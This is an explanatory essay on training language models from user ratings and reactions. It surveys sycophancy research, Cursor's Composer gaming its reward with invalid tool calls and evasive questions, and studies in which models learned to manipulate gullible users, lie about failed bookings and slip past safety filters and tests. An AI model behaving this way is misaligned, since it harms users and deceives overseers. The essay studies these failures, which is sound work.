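Few users deliberately rate answers. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings annoy people. Those who do rate answers are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 900 users like an answer and 100 dislike it, and that 1% of the first group and 10% of the second rate it. The developer receives 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, or 47% approval for an answer that 90% of users liked.

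Implicit signals come from things people do anyway, such as copying an answer, keeping a suggested edit or complaining in the next message. There are far more of them, but they are harder to read. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

The variable $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the answer, and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to copy answers of this kind. The software records only $Y$, which is 1 if the user copied the answer. If we assume that users never copy answers they dislike, a copy shows that the user liked the answer. A missing copy shows very little, because people often copy factual answers into their notes but seldom copy replies from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed them.

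Suppose users like 80% of both factual answers and chat replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat replies they like. The copying rates are then 40% and 4%, and a developer who rewarded copies would push the model towards lists of facts. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy, which here is $0.4/0.6$, or 67%, for the factual answers and $0.76/0.96$, or 79%, for the chat replies. These estimates depend on how often users copy the answers they like, which nobody records. A 4% copying rate could mean that users like 80% of replies and copy 5% of those, but it could equally mean that they like 5% and copy 80% of those. Wang and colleagues tested their method by simulating copying on datasets that already had ratings, so the test doesn't show whether they are right about real users' habits.

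Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse movements and gaze, which nearly all users produce, help predict which answers people prefer. They recorded both, using webcams for gaze, from 59 paid participants who questioned language models about Wikipedia topics. A program that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would prefer about 55% of the time, and one that also used the mouse and gaze data did so 64% of the time. The team chose topics that people had heard of but did not know well, which means few participants can have judged the answers on accuracy.

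A complaint is more informative, because it can explain what went wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on complaints directly. They give the model the original question again, this time with the user's next message $o$ added to the conversation $x$, and calculate how much the message changes the probability of each word (or part of a word) $y_i$ in the original answer:

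$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for the word and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. Training makes words with a positive $A_i$ more likely and words with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, and complains after getting a full sentence. The extra words become unlikely once the complaint is in the prompt, so training discourages them. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model, improved from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test and did no worse on the other tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on the same test but did worse on mathematics and coding.

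The user in that example knew what the instruction had been, but the same calculation would apply to a mistaken complaint. If a patient wrongly objects to a correct answer about antibiotics and the model defers to the objection, training will make the correct answer less likely for the next patient. A user who leaves without replying provides no training signal. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the curated set had no second message. Some of those users presumably had what they needed, while others had given up.

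### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can go wrong when users' ratings enter training. The company tunes its models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the company decides how much each one counts.

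In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting can have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share $w$ of the total, the flattering answer wins when

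$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w$$

which happens as soon as $w$ exceeds one third. A developer who raised $w$ from 10% to 30% would see the frank answer win every time and might conclude that thumbs were harmless.

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal it had trained on. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the A/B test. Some of the expert staff who try out each model said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

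The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback also helped to expose the fault, once people read it as evidence about the model as well as using it for training.

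OpenAI then changed its rules for launches. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a qualitative judgement and the A/B test looks good. The company said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and planning an early trial with volunteers for some updates. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had not announced this one. OpenAI published its account four days after the rollback began and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had made several changes at once and published no separate tests of them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

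### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a tool that writes and edits code for programmers, described a system that could release a new version of its model Composer every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of words and word fragments from users' work with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good.

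The speed lets the model learn almost entirely from reactions to its current behaviour. The team argues that training on older data would be more likely to push a habit past the point where it still helps. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The first two figures measure approval. They are more informative here than they would be for medical advice, because a programmer can run the code and usually reacts within an hour. However, a kept edit may still contain a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

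Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without improving its work. One involved tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so an invalid call could never lead to a bad score. Suppose success counts as +1 and failure as −1. On a task that Composer completes 30% of the time, a proper attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call counts as zero. Training therefore favoured invalid calls on tasks that Composer would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

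The other trick is harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but nothing in the reward pushed the model back towards editing, and its editing rate would have fallen sharply without a correction. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. Both tricks exploited gaps in how Cursor scored the work. In simulations, models have also learned to manipulate users.

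Jackson and colleagues concede that this sort of cheating is a greater risk when a model trains on live use, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a cheating model just gets a higher score, while real users trying to finish a job will complain. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. But users complain only about what they notice, and in both cases the reward recorded no penalty for the behaviour at fault.

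The clinic could easily make the same mistake if its developer penalised the referral adviser for every needless referral reported in a hospital letter but left out the patients who stayed at home, since no letter exists for them. "Home" would then never be penalised, and training would make it increasingly common. Cursor could at least see its editing rate fall, but the clinic would notice a similar fall in its referral rate only if someone there was tracking it.

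### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether users approve of conversations that might harm them. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values, which they call disempowerment potential. Examples include confirming a user's belief that government agents are following them, declaring a partner toxic, and scripting a breakup message word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

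The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the share with a thumbs-up to the share across all rated interactions. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| What the conversation could distort | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs it had happened |
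|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users gave a conversation a lower rating when they had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, but not when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it. In the main sample, signs of distorted beliefs were more common than signs of distorted actions (0.048% of conversations against 0.018%). A developer training on these ratings would therefore discourage the harm that users recognised and reward another that seems to have been more frequent.

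The low ratings after regret result partly from the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. The main sample contained no detected case in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted, so the rating for that category probably rests on few conversations. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and the researchers could not know how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who seek validation may also give a thumbs-up more readily. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the mix of topics is less likely to explain it.

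They then tested whether training would pass this preference on to a model. Developers often fit a preference model (also called a reward model) to people's choices between answers and use its scores as the reward. The researchers used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then picked the answer the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model did not favour such answers as strongly as raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't select against them either.

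### A year of nightly lessons

The experiments so far involve large companies, which cannot publish everything, and people whose real outcomes nobody knows. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used small models and simulated users, so the true outcome of every task was known. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, trained overnight on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes, and started the next day with the updated weights. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some lasting a simulated year.

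Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100 on tasks reserved for testing. Kongsilp compared five arrangements over 14 days.

| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's plain verdict, read without error | 42 |
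| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14 |

The self-judging models did well at first. Those that judged themselves without the user's reaction averaged 55 after a week, but then lost most of what they had gained. For a full year, Kongsilp ran five models that judged themselves using the user's reaction. They ended the year with an average score of 5, and three scored zero.

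The alternative was a frozen judge, a separate model that classifies whether the user's reaction signals success. Its weights never change during a life, so the model it judges cannot alter the standard. The judge is not given the attempt or its true result. With simulated users who reacted plainly, the five models that learned from this judge averaged 40 on day 14, although one scored only 6.

More realistic users showed that the judge could mistake politeness for approval. In one task the shopper wanted loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the judge read this as full approval with 92% confidence. Three of the five models that learned from this judge were trained on one to three such farewells on the first night, fell to a score of 3 or less the next day and never recovered. A larger model would not necessarily have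 read people better, since the 32-billion-weight model that taught the judge misread half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions it had written itself.

Kongsilp's third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite farewells and complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five models stayed close to the true-outcome models for two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after one misread farewell. But clear verdicts were rare, so the four learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons Kongsilp could not establish. The comparison also somewhat favors the third version, since its training guide included an example almost identical to the farewell that the second had misread.

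Across 97 of the 14-day lives, the share of a model's lessons that came from failed attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean that a higher share always went with a lower score. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The models that learned from true outcomes also strengthen it, since they all had high scores and no lessons from failed attempts. Without them, the correlation is −0.61. The first night is a cleaner test because every model starts at about the same level. Of 20 models with a frozen judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

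These models are tiny, and most of what they learned in WebShop was to complete a purchase, so a few wrong lessons may do less damage to a large model with more skills. But the experiment shows that a judge that is right about almost every reaction can still let in enough errors to ruin a model with few other lessons.

### What the user could not have known

Kongsilp also tested the third judge on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. In one conversation, the customer asked the model to cancel several flights. The model failed to complete the task, but the customer said it was perfect. The judge correctly classified this as sincere approval and so accepted the failed conversation as a lesson. Only 89 of the 444 conversations it accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, the customer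 had thanked the model for a failure.

The larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion weights, solved 23% of the test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. A version that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%, so some of the decline has another cause. That version's successes were mostly airline tasks, and it got worse at helping with phone plans as it learned from them. With three lives per arrangement, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance, but the 80% figure does not depend on that comparison.

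Kongsilp concludes that a reaction carries no information the user did not have. Information theory has a precise version of this. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $K$ everything the user knows when reacting, and $R$ the reaction. If the outcome can affect the reaction only through what the user knows, then by the data-processing inequality

$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;K)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Politeness, haste and misreading can lose information on the way from $K$ to $R$, but nothing can add any.

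Suppose the clinic's adviser gives a patient a 22% chance of serious illness and recommends staying at home. Ninety per cent of patients thank the nurse before they leave, whether or not they are ill, because they don't yet know. In its odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the estimate stays at 22% however many patients thank the nurse. If the nurse telephones a month later, patients know much more about whether they were ill, so their reactions are informative. Suppose 95% of those who stayed well are now grateful, compared with 20% of those who fell ill. A grateful patient's chance of having been ill drops to about 6%, and an ungrateful one's rises to about 82%.

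Reactions can also be misleading. Before any training, the judge detected approval after 30% of the failed airline conversations and only 6% of the successful ones. This is probably because some customers make requests that break the rules, and the right response is to refuse them. A doctor who declines to prescribe antibiotics for a cold can displease a patient in the same way, as can a chatbot that advises against them.

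Developers can still learn a great deal from complaints about things users can judge for themselves. Users know whether an answer followed their instructions, whether they understood it and whether its tone hurt them, and programmers know whether the code runs. Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only when the user could check the result, and proposes learning from later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, which politeness affects less. Users can seldom check personal advice when they receive it, so an early rating is a poor substitute for the outcome.

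### Where sycophancy begins

OpenAI's experience suggests that training models on users' approval makes them sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic before anyone rates its answers. Researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible: pre-training on text, instruction tuning on example conversations, or preference training on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how preference training could strengthen the habit. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, chosen so that differences in score reproduce how often raters prefer one answer to another. In the ideal case, training then turns the original model's probabilities $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

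$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states something false, and the original model agrees 40% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62% of the time, which in the standard reward model makes its score about 0.5 higher. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2 \times 0.5}$, or 2.7, and the model now agrees 64% of the time. With $\beta = 4$ it agrees 83% of the time. A fairly mild bias among raters has become a strong one in the model.

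If raters prefer corrections, the same formula makes the model less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and reduced it on the rest.

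One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would exactly cancel the raters' bias and bring agreement back to 40%. This stops preference training from making the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the model already had.

According to Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, that is most of it. They measured sycophancy at every stage of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published the intermediate versions. They used three tests. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, another how often it adopts the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, and the last how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. These are the averages across the three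 models, in per cent:

| Test | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Adopts the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Instruction tuning changed advice the most. Yang and colleagues also found the strongest internal signs of sycophancy in instruction-tuning data. Each model saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples as preference examples. They conclude that developers' choice of training text may matter more than users' preferences.

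They acknowledge an important gap in their evidence. Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the instruction-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy in the examples may have come indirectly from human raters. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones by the internal measure, as Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts.

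Part of the disagreement arises because people use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every model shifted towards B, including those that had only been pre-trained. The pre-trained models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. When a model had answered correctly and the user replied that the answer didn't seem right, most pre-trained models kept their answer, but versions with further training gave up over half of the correct answers they had held least firmly.

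Counting changed answers can hide how strongly a user's claim pulls on a model. The model changes its answer only if that pull exceeds its lead, meaning how strongly it preferred its own answer. A pull of 2 units overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Later training made the leads two to twenty times as large, so a model could change its answer less often while the user's claim pulled just as hard.

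Even these results do not show that preference training alone is to blame. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way to an objection most often straight after instruction tuning, and preference training made them do so less, while OLMo 2 models gave way more after every stage. The results also conflict with Yang and colleagues' first test, in which pre-trained models gave way most. That test used a series of written arguments with reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and looked only at the letter the model chose. The results may differ because pre-trained models are easier to persuade with text that looks like evidence.

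The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, preference training multiplies the odds of sycophancy left by earlier stages, so it can amplify sycophancy only if some already exists. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, one would expect the average change to be small and sometimes downward. Neither result shows that it is safe to train a deployed adviser on its users' ratings. Raters in preference training usually judge answers to somebody else's question, whereas users who press thumbs-up are judging answers to their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes the bias worse, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. OpenAI's thumbs data came from users rating answers to their own questions.

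## How learning from users can teach an adviser to influence them

Users' ratings can mislead a developer even when the advice does not change the users. But advice is meant to change what people believe and decide to do, and those changes affect how they feel when they rate it. An adviser that learns from ratings can therefore score higher either by giving better advice or by changing the users who rate it.

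Suppose the clinic tries two wordings of its advice to stay at home. One lists the symptoms that should bring the patient back, and 70% of patients give it a thumbs-up. The other tells them there is nothing to worry about, and 85% do. Software that keeps the better-rated wording will settle on the reassuring one after a few hundred patients. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients sent home are ill, and 80 of them come back in time if they were given the list of symptoms, but only 50 do if they were told not to worry. By choosing the reassuring wording, the software causes 30 more ill patients in every 1,000 sent home to fail to come back in time.

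A feedback channel lets an adviser learn to influence users when three conditions hold together. First, the reward depends on something in the user that the advice can change, here how worried the patient feels. Second, training or selection keeps whatever raises the reward. Third, nobody checks how the reward went up, for example by counting the ill patients who came back late. A reward based on whether the patient was already ill would not favor soothing words, because they can't change that fact. High ratings would do no harm if the clinic never used them to choose a wording.

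### Influence without intention

The clinic's software doesn't represent worry, and nobody there wanted patients to come back late. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this can happen. They use the term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The score rises if the predictions improve, but also if readers become easier to predict, perhaps because those with moderate views leave. Such a shift can also be good, as when doctors prevent an illness that a risk score predicted.

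Whether a learner picks up such a strategy depends on how the developer trains it as well as on what the score rewards. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a simple test. A program predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. In any single round, the best prediction for both is 0. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Going just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now, but if the other number has a variance of 1, it reduces the next round's expected error by 1.

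With ordinary training, which adjusts the predictions after each round to reduce that round's error, the programs kept predicting close to 0 and did not exploit this gain. The team then added population-based training, a common tuning method in which many copies of the program learn side by side and copies of the best-scoring 20% periodically replace the worst-scoring 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict above 0.5. Copies that did so had easier numbers to predict, so they scored well and were copied more often, even though the loss was unchanged and no copy had planned this.

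Making the learner short-sighted is not a complete safeguard either. In another test, one action gains half a point immediately but loses a whole point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its immediate reward should always take that action. Yet a standard learning method, set to ignore future rewards and trained on its own rather than in a population, mostly held back from it in three of five runs. The program tended to repeat its actions, so when it held back, it had usually held back in the previous round too and was already benefiting from that. It therefore learned to associate holding back with higher reward.

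The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article increases their interest in similar ones. Selecting among 20 copies of the recommender raised accuracy faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a weak system might pass a check that a stronger version would fail. Moving copies between separate environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier effects, worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news service. The simulation assumes that articles change readers, so it can't show how much they change real ones.

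Many developers have a selection step of this kind without calling it one. A company might train each version of a chatbot on single replies, which does little to reward influencing users over time, and then release the version people return to most. This choice could select for lasting effects on users without the staff knowing it.

### Preferences that advice can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why users' satisfaction may not be enough to justify an adviser's influence on them. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing people's worries about their health earns more reward than reminding them to eat well. So it soothes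 her, and she eats badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

In the paper's notation, $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind in round $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_{\theta_t}$ is the score that someone in that state would give to the AI's action $a_t$, which moves the situation from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. A system that collects a reaction in each of $H$ rounds and maximises the total is maximising

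$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The action also affects the next state of mind, $\theta_{t+1}$, so the system can raise the total by moving the person into a state that gives higher scores. For example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him the first one scores −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and each one after that scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him gives the same total after two rounds and 100 points more after three. In general, if changing someone lowers the score by $c$ once and raises it by $g$ per round afterwards, the total recovers after $c/g$ further rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for changes that cannot be undone, influence becomes the best strategy given enough rounds whenever the changed person gives a higher average score.

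The user's current wants are therefore an unsafe target, because the advice may already have changed them. Claude users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, which fits this theory.

Other targets also have problems. If only the person's final opinion counts, the system only has to get them to approve of what it did, so it is rewarded for converting Bob even in a single round. Carroll and colleagues consider this close to ordinary preference training, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. If only the original opinion counts, the system can keep people from changing their minds. For example, a therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences at the start would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he might have come to question. Planning one round ahead rules out slow persuasion but not clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the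 reader's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this problem.

The most cautious of the eight targets they compare permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. In Bob's case, the only action it permits is doing nothing. They conclude that each of the eight either encourages influence people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. They also show that the same numbers can describe welcome influence in a different story. Tutors and therapists are useful largely because people's views change, and the scores alone don't show whether a change was good.

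### Training on thumbs in four simulated settings

In theory, an adviser can earn higher rewards by influencing its users, but a real language model might not learn to do so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one would. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model with 8 billion weights that had already gone through safety training. Another language model played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, collected conversations with the new version and repeated the process. The experiments covered four settings, with about 128,000 different opening prompts in total.

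| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a habit the user wanted to indulge, such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Apparent success, although the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see that | To say the booking had worked, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
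| Advice on trying something risky | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model rarely did anything harmful, although it sometimes gave poor advice on risky choices and already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy chat, the trained model described a pharmacist's idea of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets as a temporary loan.

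The booking setting resembles Kongsilp's simulated airline desk, where customers sincerely thanked a model for cancellations it had not made, so their ratings were wrong. In the booking setting, the researchers also rewarded the model for getting such ratings, and it learned to lie.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, because many people would value a difficult truth, so they mixed two kinds of user. Background notes described the exploitable users as easily convinced by the therapist and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

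Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward, because encouragement earns high reward with one group and low reward with the other. This behavior is also hard to spot. If 2% of users are exploitable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing no exploitable user.

The model could learn to target gullible users without a description of their character. In a follow-up where half the users were exploitable, the only clue in the notes was a favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than when the notes described character. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.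 A developer who deleted personality descriptions from the prompt would remove only one of many possible clues.

### Tests and safeguards that missed it

The team gave the trained models standard published tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Even when every user in training had been exploitable, the scores were often no worse than the original model's. When 2% of users were exploitable, the differences disappeared. The tests consist of general questions, which contain few of the cues that trigger the models' harmful behaviour.

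Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing conventional safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

Using a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training helped more. The researchers tried giving this filter a general instruction, a list of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Each approach often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage users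 from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let these replies through, although it had been told that the user could not see the failed booking and that hiding an error was deceptive.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. It had learned from borderline replies that the filter classified as harmless. Training on those replies seems to have pushed the model further in the same direction.

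The researchers also asked the therapy model to write out its reasoning before it answered. This almost never stopped it from giving harmful advice. It usually wrote that encouraging the user was good for them, sometimes misreading the user's message to justify this. Its training had included no written reasoning, so it had not practised these justifications. Written reasoning of this kind is poor evidence of why a model gives its advice, so a developer who relied on it as a check could easily be falsely reassured.

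### Objections and later evidence

The simulated users are the obvious weakness. The researchers wrote the instructions that made them exploitable, the booking tool never worked, and risky choices turned out well by design. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does. They add that, given the 2% result, only a small minority of real users would need to behave like this. That answers the objection that most people are sensible, but real vulnerable people may not reward harmful advice as consistently as the simulated ones did, and a weaker or noisier reward might teach the model much less.

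To answer the objection that the model was small, the team repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Harmful behaviour increased in all of them. These models are still small by current standards, and a larger one might resist such training better or be better at identifying users it can exploit. The researchers also tried rewarding whole conversations of up to ten turns, which in theory should favour influence more, but training became unstable and the harm did not grow significantly.

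The researchers used simulated users because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be costly and perhaps unethical. As evidence from real people, they cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues, in which people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training on feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. That evidence now looks weak. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the study's code that made its training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. Carroll had relied on the study himself as a lead author of the work with simulated users. The critics do not dispute that training on human feedback creates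 an incentive to mislead.

Reports from working products describe a milder problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a model that a team running public chatbot characters built to predict when users would press thumbs-up. People often press it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and goodnights are common, so the predictor scored flattery highly. They seldom press it after a clarifying question, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. The team decided such predictors were too easy to exploit to be used directly in training, and now uses them only as one extra score when ranking candidate answers. These biases favour pleasing users more than changing them, but they come from real people's ratings.

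*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measures inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing something the user said when the answer should have corrected or qualified it. In three large collections of human choices between answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right, but on false claims about moral and personal matters it reached 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own prompts.

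The Meta team also trained a small model on an automated judge's scores. When the judge's instructions stressed a value such as supportiveness, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when they stressed the opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 pairs of instructions. But the researchers had chosen values likely to show a difference, and among 20 values picked at random the differences went in both directions. Ordinary training data thus seems to affect a model's behaviour much less than the simulated users did.

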